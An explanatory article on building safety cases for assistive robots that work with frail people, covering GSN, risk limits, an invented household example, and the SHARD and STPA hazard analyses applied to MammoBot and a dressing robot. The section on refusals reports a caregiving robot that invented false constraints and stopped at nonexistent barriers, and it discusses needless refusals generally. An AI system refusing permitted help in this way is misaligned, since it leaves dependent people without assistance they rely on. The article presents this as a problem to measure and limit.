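# The safety case for assistive robots that work close to vulnerable people

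## What a safety case is and what these robots do

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Companies that run oil platforms, railways and nuclear plants have written them for decades. The same method suits assistive robots, which fetch and hand things to people who are frail, disabled or living with dementia, or wipe, dress, feed or steady them. Such a robot works within arm's reach of someone who may be unable to push it away, so whoever puts it into service needs stronger evidence that it is safe than a good demonstration.

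*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adopts a widely used definition of a safety case, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for one application in one operating environment. A safety case for a robot that carries laundry along a care-home corridor therefore doesn't support using the same robot to feed someone with a spoon.

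### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a care provider wants a wheeled robot to bring a lidded cup of water to a woman who spends most of the day in an armchair and has a weak grip. The top claim is that the robot can do this in her living room, with a carer in the building, at an acceptable level of risk. Four subclaims support it: the robot cannot strike or squeeze her hard enough to injure her; it releases the cup only once she has hold of it; it backs off if she starts to stand; and a carer reaches her within two minutes if anything goes wrong. Each subclaim is backed by evidence, such as force measurements on an instrumented dummy, a log of several hundred handovers to people with weak hands, or the home's own records of how fast staff answer calls. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. In this case, it is that the developer listed every way the task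 could hurt her and that each one falls under one of the four subclaims. A reviewer can challenge any part of this and might object, for example, that the dummy had the forearm of a healthy young man or that the list left out the risk of someone filling the cup with hot tea.

Engineers usually draw such a case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) sets out the rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A claim goes in a rectangle, the reasoning that links it to its subclaims in a parallelogram, and a reference to a piece of evidence in a circle. An oval with the letter A marks an assumption, which the standard defines as a statement intentionally left unsubstantiated. Solid arrowheads show support and hollow ones show context. The arrows may never form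 a loop, because a claim would then support itself. In a diagram for the cup of water, a sceptical reader should start with the oval reading "the list of hazards is complete". SCSC warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of anything in the diagram. *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, from the British Ministry of Defence (MOD), describes claim trees as a simplified version of GSN.

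For systems that make decisions without direct human control, Hawkins and colleagues split the top claim into one about the system inside its defined operating context and one about what happens when it is outside that context. In the cup-of-water example, the second claim has to cover a grandchild running in, or the woman having slid from the chair to the floor. They take an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, but acknowledge that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous machine than from a conventional one, and that new risks have to be weighed against the machine's possible safety benefits.

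### Where safety cases come from

Safety cases developed in response to industrial disasters. A 1976 accident at a small chemical plant in Seveso, Italy, led to European legislation on major hazards. On 6 July 1988 an explosion destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* says the central recommendation of the public inquiry, led by Lord Cullen, was that the operator or owner of every offshore installation should prepare a safety case and submit it for acceptance. Regulations requiring this came into force in 1993.

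Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed the use of safety cases in six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Under the older, prescriptive approach, the regulator wrote technical requirements and a firm claimed safety by meeting them. Critics thought this produced paperwork without understanding and slowed new technology. With safety cases, the regulator instead sets a goal, and the firm has to show how it meets that goal with its own equipment in its own setting. This is a better fit than fixed rules for a robot whose software may change several times a year, although the resulting safety case is harder to assess.

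A certificate states that a product met a list of requirements when it was assessed, and a checklist records that certain items are in place. Either can serve as evidence in a safety case, but neither contains the reasoning that connects that evidence to a particular person in a particular setting. A safety case also guarantees less than people tend to expect from an official document. *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, HSE's guidance for its inspectors, describes acceptance as a matter of professional judgement that "does not mean that the installation is safe". In this guidance, "demonstrate" means show rather than prove. Inspectors accept a case based on the information in it, without first verifying that information.

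Lord Cullen thought a safety case should be written first for the operators and second for the regulator. When firms write mainly for the regulator, safety cases can become box-ticking, a criticism that Sujan and colleagues take seriously. They found growing interest in using safety cases in healthcare, mainly for health software and devices such as infusion pumps, but little established evidence on whether they improve safety management there.

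### The robots

In *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) distinguish assistive robots, which help a disabled person move, wash or eat, from socially assistive robots, which help by talking and prompting, and service robots, which carry things and disinfect, but note that these categories often overlap in practice. The overlap matters for a safety case because a robot bought to remind someone to drink may well have an arm, and someone will eventually ask it to fetch the drink.

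Stretch 4 is one such robot, with a wheeled base, a mast and a single arm. Hello Robot's *Meet Stretch 4* lists it as 46 kg, 160 cm tall and 45 cm wide, with a payload of 2.5 kg when the arm is extended and 4 kg when it is drawn in. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a Stretch 4 in New Hampshire that reminds a 59-year-old man with dementia and a brain injury to eat lunch and drink water, and shows him exercise videos. In the maker's own account, published in Disabled World's *Stretch 4* (2026), people with quadriplegia have used the same model, through a phone, to fetch a drink, close the blinds and feed themselves. The hardware is identical, but the two safety cases would have little in common, because a robot that talks to a man on his feet near it poses different risks from one used to put a utensil in the mouth of someone who cannot lift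 a hand.

The maker promises on its product page that the robot can "safely work shoulder to shoulder with people". Its chief executive, Aaron Edsinger, was more careful when he told The Robot Report that the company is still building the safety layer and would not call the robot safety-certified. He is confident because the robot's weight sits low and the motors that lift its arm do not have to work against gravity. These are sound reasons, and they belong in a safety case under a claim about tipping or the arm dropping, but they have no bearing on whether the robot offers the cup to the right person.

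Arms for feeding, dressing, grooming and bathing are meant to touch the body. Some stand beside a bed or table, and *Wheelchair-Mounted Robotic Arms* (2025) reviews those that travel with the user. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embodiment Meets Environment* that most such systems work reliably because their builders tuned them to one task in one place. A different room or different furniture often means extensive manual reconfiguration. The narrow setting makes the claim in a safety case easier to support, but moving the bed may be enough to invalidate it.

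Walking aids and lifting devices support part of a person's weight. They include powered walking frames and exoskeletons, and *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) also covers robots that help carers lift patients into bed. The University of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare* describes CHIRON, a prototype that hangs from the ceiling and assists frail older adults. Its developers trained preliminary models to detect the stages of rising from a chair and to distinguish the patterns of two people. If a device like this stops at the wrong stage, its user is left partway between sitting and standing.

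The most ambitious claims are about humanoid robots, but reported uses are more modest. In June 2026 the Chinese company ZuoWei Technology launched two humanoids to help with bathing, toileting, feeding and moving about (*ZUOWEI Unveils Humanoid Care Robots to Address Global Aging Challenges*, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *How large is China's companion robot market?* that robots at a nursing home in Shenzhen lead tai chi, play chess, deliver small items and fold clothes. A two-legged robot can also trip and land on someone who cannot get out of the way, a hazard that a low, wheeled robot largely avoids. ABC News raises this danger for people with limited mobility.

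### Programmed motion and learned policies

A programmed robot moves according to rules an engineer wrote. To offer a spoonful of soup, the program might find the mouth in the camera image, compute a path to a point a few centimetres short of the lips, follow that path at a fixed speed and wait for the person to lean forward. An assessor can find the speed and stopping distance in the code, then test both.

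A learned policy is a trained model, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings and often a spoken or written instruction into robot motion. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, commonly until its output resembles a large set of demonstrations. In use, the network takes in the latest camera image and joint positions, produces the next small movement, and repeats this many times during a task. If the robot stops a spoon short of the lips, it does so because spoons stopped there in training, and nobody can point to a line of code that sets this rule. A vision-language-action model is a learned policy built on a model that had already been trained on images and text. Robots running these models have cleaned kitchens and folded laundry, and the models are attractive because they can cope with objects and rooms that no engineer anticipated.

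Training data are a weak point for robots used in care. RT-1, an early policy from Google, needed about 130,000 demonstrations collected over 17 months, and Wu and colleagues observe that most robot datasets come from rooms with no people in them. The people who most need a robot's help appear least in the data. A policy may therefore handle mugs very well but have had no training with people whose hands shake.

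Many systems mix the two approaches. Wu and colleagues' system has a library of skills, some programmed (drive to this point) and some learned (cutting). A separate component, the guard, sits between the skills and the motors and checks, limits or stops the robot's actions. In their knife example, the guard keeps the robot at least 10 cm from any person. It computes h = d − 0.1, where d is the distance in metres between robot and person, and treats any state with h below zero as unsafe. It then alters the commanded joint speeds so that the closer h is to zero, the more slowly it is allowed to fall, and it never drops below zero. This method is sound as long as d is accurate, but the robot gets d from a model of the scene built from its camera images, which may miss an arm under a blanket. The 10 cm minimum would also have to change for feeding, because the spoon has to reach the mouth.

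### What vulnerability means to an engineer

For design purposes, a care recipient is vulnerable if an ordinary error would injure them more than it would a healthy adult, or if they are less able to avoid, stop or report the error.

Some of this vulnerability is physical. Thin skin can tear under rubbing or dragging that would leave a factory worker unmarked, so a low peak force is not enough to show that a robot can safely pull a sleeve along someone's arm. In a person with brittle bones, a stumble can lead to a fracture. Someone with poor balance may fall without being touched, just by stepping back from a robot that came too close. Slow reactions make warnings less useful, since a beep half a second before the arm moves does not help a person who needs two seconds to pull away.

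The rest concerns communication and power. A person who has lost speech after a stroke cannot call out "stop". A person with impaired memory may agree to the robot in the morning and be frightened of it a few hours later. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues add failing hearing and eyesight, and note that homes can be noisy enough to make speech recognition unreliable. The robot's warning and the person's reply can therefore both fail at the same time. Dependence is easier to overlook. Someone who relies on the robot for lunch cannot refuse its help without missing the meal, and may put up with rough handling that a customer would complain about.

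Few people have all of these traits. A young man with a spinal injury may have a perfect memory and quick speech but be unable to push a spoon aside. A woman with early dementia may be strong enough to wrench the robot's arm off course.

Standard industrial safeguards are often designed for a trained adult who can step away. A warning light works only if someone sees it and remembers what it means, and an emergency button works only if someone can reach it. Stopping the robot, the usual last resort, is also less useful around vulnerable people. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, cautions that an immediate halt can itself be hazardous when the robot is bearing a load or is in physical contact with someone. After a protective stop, which is a halt triggered by a safety function, somebody also has to come and restart the machine.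 In a care home that may take only minutes, but in a private home the gaps between visits can be long, and the person may be left waiting partly dressed.

### Four layers

The safety argument for a robot of this kind has four layers, and none is sufficient alone. The mechanical layer covers whether the robot's forces, stability and stopping behaviour will avoid injuring the care recipient. An arm could meet this requirement and still feed dry toast to a woman who cannot swallow solids. The model layer covers whether perception, planning and learned control choose suitable actions, but a worn gripper can drop a cup even when the policy correctly chose to hold it. The relationship layer covers whether the care recipient and the carers understand the robot, agree to its help and trust it only as much as they should. They may do all of this and still not notice that last night's software update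 made the arm faster. The institutional layer covers standards, law and the care provider's duties. Every certificate and training record may be in order while a resident who cannot speak turns her head away from the spoon.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* divides the subject differently, into model, system, evidence and deployment layers, but similarly warns that a stable controller can accurately carry out an unsafe goal, and that parts that each passed verification can fail together because their assumptions conflict. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that improving safety at one layer does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. Both papers are surveys, so they offer reasons and collected examples but don't measure how often such conflicts occur. In the cup of water example, a conflict would arise if the force tests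 assumed that the woman stays seated, but her carer had started encouraging her to get up and meet the robot.

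## Stating the claim: which robot, which person, which home

To be usable, the top claim of a safety case must specify the robot, the person, the home and how much harm is acceptable, all before the robot arrives. "The robot is safe" is not usable because no observation would contradict it. If the robot bruises someone, its maker can reply that the person moved unexpectedly, that the room was dark, or that one bruise a year is acceptable.

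### An invented example

The robot and household in this example are invented, and later parts of the argument use them again. The robot weighs 40 kg and has wheels, one arm and a top speed of 0.6 m/s. Its wheels meet the floor 0.20 m to either side of its centre line, a distance called its half-width of support. It fetches objects for a woman of 84 and wipes her forearms. She has osteoporosis, thin skin and early dementia, and she uses a walking frame. Her daughter and a visiting carer are sometimes in the home. The robot touches her about 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, counting each wiping stroke and each handover in which the gripper meets her hand.

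### What the claim has to name

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) formally defines safety relative to a command c, a scene E and a user profile u, written Safe(c, E, u). A command is safe if, while carrying it out, the robot never enters a state that is a foreseeable hazardous situation for that command, scene and user. If the command is "wipe the forearm", dragging a dry cloth across the skin is a nuisance for a healthy man of 40, but should be listed as a hazardous situation for the woman in the example. The definition covers only hazards that someone foresaw, so the top claim also needs an overall limit on harm that includes harm from unforeseen hazards.

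*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says a top claim should identify details including the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, the environment, who has authority over the robot and what risk is acceptable. It rejects labels such as "indoor operation" because they omit details that affect the risk. In the example, the version is this base and arm, wiping pad and software release, and an update voids the claim until someone reviews the change. The two tasks are to fetch objects of up to 1 kg from a written list that excludes hot drinks, medicines and anything sharp, and to wipe her forearms while she sits in her armchair.

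The safety claim needs to describe the person in as much detail as the robot. "An older adult" doesn't specify whose body and reactions set the standard for safety, and it could hide an assumption about what she will do for herself. The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* describes a home robot, Care-O-bot, that alerts its user to an appliance left on but relies on her to switch it off. The design has a good purpose, to keep people active, but it makes safety depend on her memory. A claim for a woman with early dementia cannot assume that she will act on a warning.

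Deciding how finely to describe the rooms is harder. Hawkins and colleagues describe an office robot whose operating conditions mention "doors" but not their material, although some laser sensors cannot detect a translucent door. They also want children and adults listed separately where the difference affects safety. But a list of every object in a home, with its size, colour and texture, would be too long for anyone to analyse. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, recommend starting with a coarse description and adding detail only where the safety analysis shows that it matters. For example, the description should include wet floors if the robot's wheels can slip on them, but it doesn't need to include where the water came from.

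Claims about supervision are easy to get wrong. HSE's *Risks to Service users known to self-hoist and transfer* covers people who use ceiling hoists alone and anyone likely to try when no carer is there. The claim "a carer is present during wiping" can fail in the same way. If the woman can start a wipe by asking for one, she will sooner or later ask after the carer has left, so the robot must not start unless someone has checked in.

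The claim also needs to state the period it covers, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury each week comes to about 5% over a year. With an end date, someone has to reassess a person whose condition is likely to get worse. Six months seems reasonable for early dementia, though that is a judgement and a clinician might well want three.

### How narrow to make it

Each restriction makes the claim easier to support but the robot less useful. If the developer limited the claim to people with no cognitive impairment who walk unaided, it could assume that the person understands a spoken warning and can step back, and the tests would be much simpler. But this claim would exclude the woman in the example and most of the people who have a strong reason to want such a robot. If she got one anyway, the safety case would not apply to her.

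Requiring a carer in the room has a different drawback. The carer could wipe the woman's arms in the time it takes to watch the robot do it, and the robot would be idle when the woman is alone and wants a drink.

Osborne and Hawkins propose a compromise between these extremes, called a reduced operational domain model. When something about the robot or its surroundings changes for the worse, the robot keeps working under tighter restrictions, provided someone has shown that the smaller set of activities is still safe. In the example, the robot may fetch at any time but may wipe only while the daughter or carer is in the home. The carer can be in another room, cooking lunch for instance. The developer must produce two sets of evidence, and the robot must reliably detect who is at home.

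The people who will live with these choices should help make them. The Bristol Robotics Laboratory and the charity Designability drew the use cases for their ceiling-mounted robot, CHIRON, from potential users, therapists, paid carers and regulators, according to the University of York. A developer working alone might never learn that a woman prefers to have her arms wiped before her daughter arrives.

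### An absolute limit on harm

One way to set the tolerated risk is to fix a ceiling that applies to everybody. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets out the best-known British version. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for the public, meaning people who bear a risk for the good of society. For workers, the limit is 1 in 1,000. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, people may tolerate a risk for the sake of its benefits, provided those responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable.

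The argument for a ceiling is based on fairness. HSE describes it as starting from the premise that all individuals have an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. On that view, the many dangers the woman already faces don't justify exposing her to a large new one.

HSE's figures fit the example only roughly. They cover deaths, whereas this robot is far more likely to tear skin or cause a fall. They come from the activities that are hardest to control, and HSE says they "rarely bite" because most British industries do much better. The woman also benefits from the robot herself, so she is not quite the bystander the public limit is meant to protect. HSE adds that society may object strongly to a hazard with a low average risk if it falls unfairly on vulnerable groups, which is a reason to aim well below the limit. The example therefore uses 1 in 100,000 a year for a death caused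 by the robot, a tenth of the public limit. No realistic number of trials could confirm that figure directly, so the support has to come mostly from physical limits on what the robot can do.

### A comparison with care as it is now

The other approach is to compare the harm the robot does with the harm done by existing care. An absolute limit doesn't account for what happens to her without the robot, so it could rule out a machine that prevents more falls than it causes.

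In the United States, one in four people aged 65 and over reports a fall each year, and about 37% of them report an injury that needed treatment or limited their activity for at least a day, according to the CDC's *Older Adult Falls Data*. Fall deaths reached 78.4 per 100,000 older adults in 2024. In 2023, the rate was 62.8 per 100,000 among women aged 75 to 84 and 319.7 among women aged 85 and over, according to CDC figures in Becker's Hospital Review's *Unintentional fall deaths rise among older adults*.

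If the woman has the average risk for her age group, her yearly chance of dying from a fall is already about six times HSE's public limit. A rule that the robot may be no more dangerous than her present falls would therefore allow a risk that HSE considers unacceptable. It would also allow five times as much risk from her 85th birthday. A robot at the 1 in 100,000 ceiling would add less than 2% to her existing risk, before or after that birthday.

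For minor injuries, skin tears are a closer comparison, since the robot wipes her arms. *Development of a multivariable prognostic prediction model for skin tears* (El Genedy-Kalyoncu, Völzer and Kottner, 2025) analysed 101 nursing-home residents in Berlin, with a mean age of 84.7, who had no skin tears at the start. Dermatologists examined them from head to toe 12 weeks later and found new tears on 19. At 20 touches a day, or 1,680 in 12 weeks, a robot that tore skin once in about 8,000 touches would by itself produce the same rate. The example sets a limit about nine times stricter, at one tear in ten years of use, or one in 73,000 touches.

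That sum is less precise than it looks. The woman lives at home and walks, while the Berlin residents were substantially dependent on care. The count would probably have missed any tear that opened and healed between the two examinations. El Genedy-Kalyoncu and colleagues also cite surveys in which the share of residents with a skin tear ranges from 3% in Belgium to 20.8% in Canada, so a developer's estimate would depend heavily on which country's survey it used.

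Fall figures vary for similar reasons. Half of people over 80 fall at least once a year, according to the County Durham and Darlington NHS Foundation Trust. Trinity College Dublin's *One in eight older people in Ireland require medical attention* (2026) counts only falls that needed medical care, among people aged 70 and over. It also reports that one in sixteen goes to an emergency department after a fall each year. In the example, the robot may cause an injury needing hospital treatment at most once in 1,000 years of use, about a sixtieth of that emergency department rate.

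Injuries during lifting and transfers are even harder to turn into a rate. This robot does not lift anyone, but hoists provide the nearest thing to a long record of care equipment that acts on the body. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices in Britain, gave counts in *Freedom of Information request on hoisting incidents (FOI 21/951)* (2022) that add up to 599 incidents with hoists and slings from 2014 to 2020, 19 of which involved a death. The reply does not give the number of transfers, so the rate would be one death in about 500,000 transfers if there were ten million in those years, but one in about 50 million if there were a billion.

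Other records do not fill the gap. NHS England (2015) searched its incident reports from 2011 to 2014 for the words "hoist" and "sling" and found 7,881. Its reviewers read all the reports of death and severe harm and 300 of the less serious ones, and judged 15 relevant to falls from hoists. The Office for National Statistics explained in *FOI Ref* that it has several codes for deaths from falls in England and Wales but none for hoists. In *Reported Incidents Involving Non-medical Care Workers and Nursery Teachers in Hospitals*, a Japanese analysis of 95 incidents that affected patients, 48 happened while staff were repositioning or transferring someone. Cognitive impairment featured in 29 and osteoporosis in 25. The woman in the example has both, but nobody can work out her risk from these counts without knowing how many such patients staff moved without incident.

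The records are probably worse in private homes. *Healthy Aging Requires a Healthy Home Care Workforce* attributes gaps in American data on home care workers' injuries to under-developed reporting. Those workers can at least claim compensation, but a bruise on someone with dementia may go unrecorded. A robot with sensors logs every bump, so even an honest comparison could make it look worse than the care it replaces.

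A sensible claim uses the ceiling for the individual and keeps the comparison as a second check. The provider can learn very little from one household about whether the robot has changed the number of falls, since even a woman with a 50% chance of falling each year may go two years without a fall. A provider with several hundred robots could compare falls before and after the robots were introduced or, better, between similar people with and without a robot.

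### When the robot refuses or stops

Incident records also miss the harm people suffer when they go without help. Nobody files a report when a woman drinks too little because fetching water is tiring. HSE's *Moving and handling equipment* makes this point about care homes with a blanket "no lifting" policy, which removes some handling risks but overlooks what people gain from help with moving. A robot that refuses every difficult request would have the same fault, even though it would have very few recorded accidents.

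Needless stops are a technical problem. Wu and colleagues tested their caregiving robot in 130 simulated household environments, 30 of them with equipment such as hospital beds and hoists. When they removed the part of the system that models the context of the interaction, the robot often generated several false constraints at once. No movement could satisfy them all, so the robot frequently stopped at a barrier that did not exist.

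Even a justified stop can leave the person to solve the problem. *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) describes a home robot that estimates the risk of each route and favours safer ones, even if they are longer. When its way is blocked, it can ask the person to move, for example by saying "please move to the left", and if no safe option remains, it waits. This is sensible around a fit adult, but the woman in the example would have to turn with a walking frame to comply, which may be more dangerous than letting the robot pass slowly.

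Suppose she asks for ten things a day and the robot needlessly refuses one. If she fetches half of the refused items herself, she makes about 180 extra trips a year, each with one hand off the frame on the way back. The robot's record would not include a fall on one of these trips unless the claim required it. She may also stop paying attention to a robot that often fails to help. In experiments in a home-like setting, the University of York's *Assuring safety and social credibility* project found that a robot with inadequate social behaviour was also less effective at its safety-related behaviour. It seems plausible that pointless stopping has a similar effect, though the project's summary does not report a direct test of this.

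*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* divides trials that ended safely without finishing the task into justified interventions and unnecessary interruptions. The claim should limit only the unnecessary interruptions, because limiting justified interventions would pressure the developer to make the robot carry on when it ought to stop.

### The top claim and when it lapses

These choices give the following top claim for the example. Its figures are illustrative, and a real household and provider might choose others.

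> For six months after installation, this robot, with its listed hardware and software release, can fetch listed objects of up to 1 kg for this woman in her living room, kitchen and hall, and can wipe her forearms while she sits in her armchair. It wipes only while her daughter or the carer is in the home and has checked in. At other times it only fetches, and someone on call can reach her within 15 minutes. The yearly chance that the robot causes her death is below 1 in 100,000, that it causes an injury needing hospital treatment is below 1 in 1,000, and that it causes a skin tear is below 1 in 10. It needlessly refuses or abandons no more than 1 request in 50. Any injury that happens within 2 m of the moving robot, or within ten minutes of a refusal, counts as caused by the robot unless an independent reviewer finds another cause.

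The last sentence matters because the robot can cause a fall without touching her, and the provider could otherwise blame every such fall on her age.

When one of the conditions fails, the claim no longer justifies relying on the robot for the affected task. The robot may still be safe, but the evidence doesn't cover the current situation. Some conditions lapse for an afternoon, and others lapse until someone reassesses the person.

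| What changes | Why the evidence no longer applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A child visits | The tests involved adults; a child may grab the arm or run behind the base | The robot parks with its arm folded until the child has left |
| She begins to shuffle or freeze, or has a fall | The robot's distances assume her earlier way of walking | It moves only while she is seated, until a physiotherapist has seen her |
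| A skin tear or purple patches appear on her forearm | Her skin is more fragile than the skin the wiping limits assume | Wiping stops; fetching continues |
| She no longer recognises the robot, or is afraid of it | She may pull away or strike out in ways the tests left out | The robot parks until her daughter, the carer and a clinician have reviewed its use |
| Nobody on call can reach her within 15 minutes | She could be left waiting beside a stopped robot | The robot finishes any handover, then parks |

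The skin condition has good support. Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk factors for skin tears in the older adults*, pooled earlier studies and found that a previous skin tear multiplied the odds of having one by 9.34, with a very wide range of uncertainty (1.52 to 57.40). Leaving out one outlying study lowered the estimate to 3.81 (2.65 to 5.49), which is probably the better figure to use. Purpura, the purple patches caused by bleeding under the skin, multiplied the odds by 3.31. Location matters too. In *The prevalence and associated factors of skin tears in Belgian nursing homes*, three quarters of the tears were on the lower arms or legs, and this robot wipes the forearm.

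Someone also has to notice when a condition fails. The daughter can tell the robot that a grandchild is coming. But a decline in her mother's walking takes weeks, and two people who each see her mother for an hour at a time may miss it. In the example, the carer therefore watches the mother get up and cross the living room every Monday and records the result. If a Monday passes without a record, the robot moves only while the mother is seated.

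## Finding the hazards

The conditions in the top claim came from thinking about what might go wrong for one woman in one home. That is a reasonable start, but a hazard nobody thinks of gets no safeguard or test. Safety engineers therefore use methods that cover every step of a task. Researchers have applied two of these, SHARD and STPA, to robots that dress people or hold them in position.

### SHARD: five questions about every step

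SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) is based on HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which the process industries have used since the 1960s. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a plant's design with guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" and works out what each would mean for, say, the flow in a pipe.

Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, adapted this idea to computer systems. He applied the guide words to a "service", meaning the delivery of information with a given value at a given time. The five guide words are omission, commission, early, late and value. When a robot hands over a cup, omission means it never lets go, and commission means it lets go when it should be holding on. Early means it lets go before the person has a grip, and late means it is still holding on when the person pulls. Value covers wrong quantities,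 such as a grip force that crushes the cup.

The analysts first ask the designer to explain how the system should work, including at start-up and after a power cut. They study the outputs first and work back to the inputs, because an internal error is easier to judge once they know which output errors are dangerous. For each guide word, they write down what the deviation would be, look for plausible causes, trace the effects and check what protection the design already has. If a guide word makes no sense for a step, they record "N/A" so a reviewer can see that they considered it.

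If the protection is inadequate, the analysts recommend a change. Pumfrey prefers first to eliminate the hazard, then to make it less likely, then to reduce its effects and, as a last resort, to add a warning.

Pumfrey stresses that SHARD sets requirements and provides no evidence of how safe the finished system is. In a safety case, a SHARD table supports the claim that the team searched systematically for hazards. Tests still have to show that the robot meets the resulting requirements. The table is also much less useful if the finished robot differs from the design.

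### STPA: who controls what

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on the idea that accidents can happen when every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes brake pedals that broke in a flight simulator but not in the real aircraft. The simulator left out the small dip of the nose as an aircraft stops. Without that feedback, pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The best remedy was to change the software rather than the pedals.

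The method has four steps. The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the states of the whole system that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what feedback they get in return. In the running example, the robot's controller moves the arm, the woman can tell it to stop, and the carer can check in, pause it and resume. Next, the analysts look for commands that would be unsafe. Finally, they look for reasons why someone or something might give those commands, and why the robot might fail to carry out a safe one.

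A command can be unsafe in four ways: it is missing when needed, it does harm when given, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. The analysts must also state the context. "The robot releases the cup" describes normal operation, but adding "before she has closed her fingers" makes it an unsafe control action. The context must describe what is actually happening. If the robot wrongly detects that she has a grip, that error is a cause and belongs in the last step.

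Leveson and Thomas say these four types of unsafe action are provably complete, but nobody can prove that a team has thought of every context, such as a visiting grandchild or an arm under a blanket. They also tell analysts to list an unsafe action even if a safeguard already covers it, since the safeguard may not work in the worst case. The analysis covers people as well as machines, so a carer's commands appear in the table beside the robot's.

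### MammoBot: holding a patient still

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies both methods to MammoBot, a prototype that supports patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays. Staff cannot hold these patients themselves because of the radiation. Two robot arms, each with a shaped support that goes under one of the patient's arms, move her into position and keep her there, so the robot could not do its job if it had to stop on contact. Force sensors regulate how firmly the robot pushes, and thermal cameras track the patient's posture.

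The team began with workshops in which a radiographer mapped the existing procedure and roboticists explained what the arms could do. Representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity, described the difficulties that people with limited mobility face, and the team added comfort checks in response. The resulting workflow has eight stages: start the system, identify the next X-ray view, detect the patient's posture, plan the arms' path, move her into position, make fine adjustments, take the X-ray and release her. The team also wrote 19 initial requirements.

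Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts then applied SHARD to each action and decision in the workflow. They listed 77 deviations and rated each one high, medium, low or "annoyance". They rated seven of the 12 deviations in which something happened too early high, but only two of the 14 in which something happened too late. Those two were slow detection of a fault and a slow response to a request to stop. Ten of the other late deviations were rated an annoyance. The difference makes sense because moving before a patient is ready can hurt her, while moving a little late usually just makes her wait. The team also rated 9 of the 15 wrong-value deviations high, including a path planned with the wrong angles or units.

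For STPA, the team looked only at what people might do. They found 35 unsafe control actions and attributed each to the radiographer or the patient. A radiographer might approve a path without checking its safety margins, or miss signs of pain. A patient might move unexpectedly, misunderstand an instruction or be unable to say that something hurts. The radiographer therefore needs a clearer display and staged confirmations, and the patient needs a way to stop the robot with very little effort.

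Stefanakos and colleagues also list seven "common user errors" that can occur at any stage:

- missing a required step
- receiving unclear feedback from the system
- misreading its status
- acting too early or too late
- trusting the automation too much
- having physical or cognitive limitations that affect the interaction
- misinterpreting instructions

Two of these are not really user errors, because unclear feedback is a fault in the robot's design and a physical limitation is the reason the patient needs the robot. Stefanakos and colleagues build most of the remedies into the machine, whereas a manufacturer that took the label "user error" literally might respond with a training leaflet.

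All 19 original requirements were rewritten, and eight were added. One of the originals required the robot to respond to the radiographer's commands in under a second. In the new version, the robot carries out a command only after it has finished starting up, confirmed a valid posture and confirmed that the patient is ready. The one-second limit applies once those conditions are met. The added requirements include a waiting period after any change of posture and a fresh check of posture, path and readiness after any interruption.

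Some of the new requirements still need work. The waiting period has no stated length, so a tester could not yet fail the robot for cutting it short. Another requirement has the arms go into a low-force, low-rigidity posture after a fault or interruption, before anyone steps in. A patient leaning on them could lose her support, which is why the team had rated an unintended release as a high hazard. The requirement should also ensure that she has other support before the arms go slack.

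The study's main finding is that many hazards came from premature or otherwise mistimed actions and misread system states rather than broken parts. The choice of methods partly explains this, because two of SHARD's five guide words concern timing and the team applied STPA only to people. We therefore can't infer much about what share of real injuries would have these causes, but the finding is good evidence that looking only for broken parts would have missed many plausible ways to hurt a patient.

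Stefanakos and colleagues analysed a planned workflow, relied on expert judgement to rate severity and have not yet run patient trials. Their setting also differs from a home. A patient would encounter MammoBot about once every three years, with a trained radiographer in charge. The woman in the running example has contact with her robot about 20 times a day, so habit and overtrust matter more for her.

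### What the methods miss

In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021) looked for shortcomings in the same two methods by applying them to a two-armed Baxter robot that helps someone into a jacket, a surgical gown or shoes. One researcher carried out the hazard analysis, and another then assessed the methods. SHARD, applied to a flow chart of the task, identified 105 hazards from robot errors, and STPA identified 41 from user errors. The more serious hazards included pulling or collision when the person lost balance or became tangled in the garment.

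According to the assessment, both methods may not fully cover the timing of joint actions. This seems to conflict with the MammoBot study, in which timing hazards were prominent. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Mammography has fixed stages, and the team could write down what must be true before each one starts, so it is clear what counts as early. When a person pushes an arm into a sleeve while a robot pulls the sleeve up, both keep adjusting to each other, so there may be no single correct moment to compare against.

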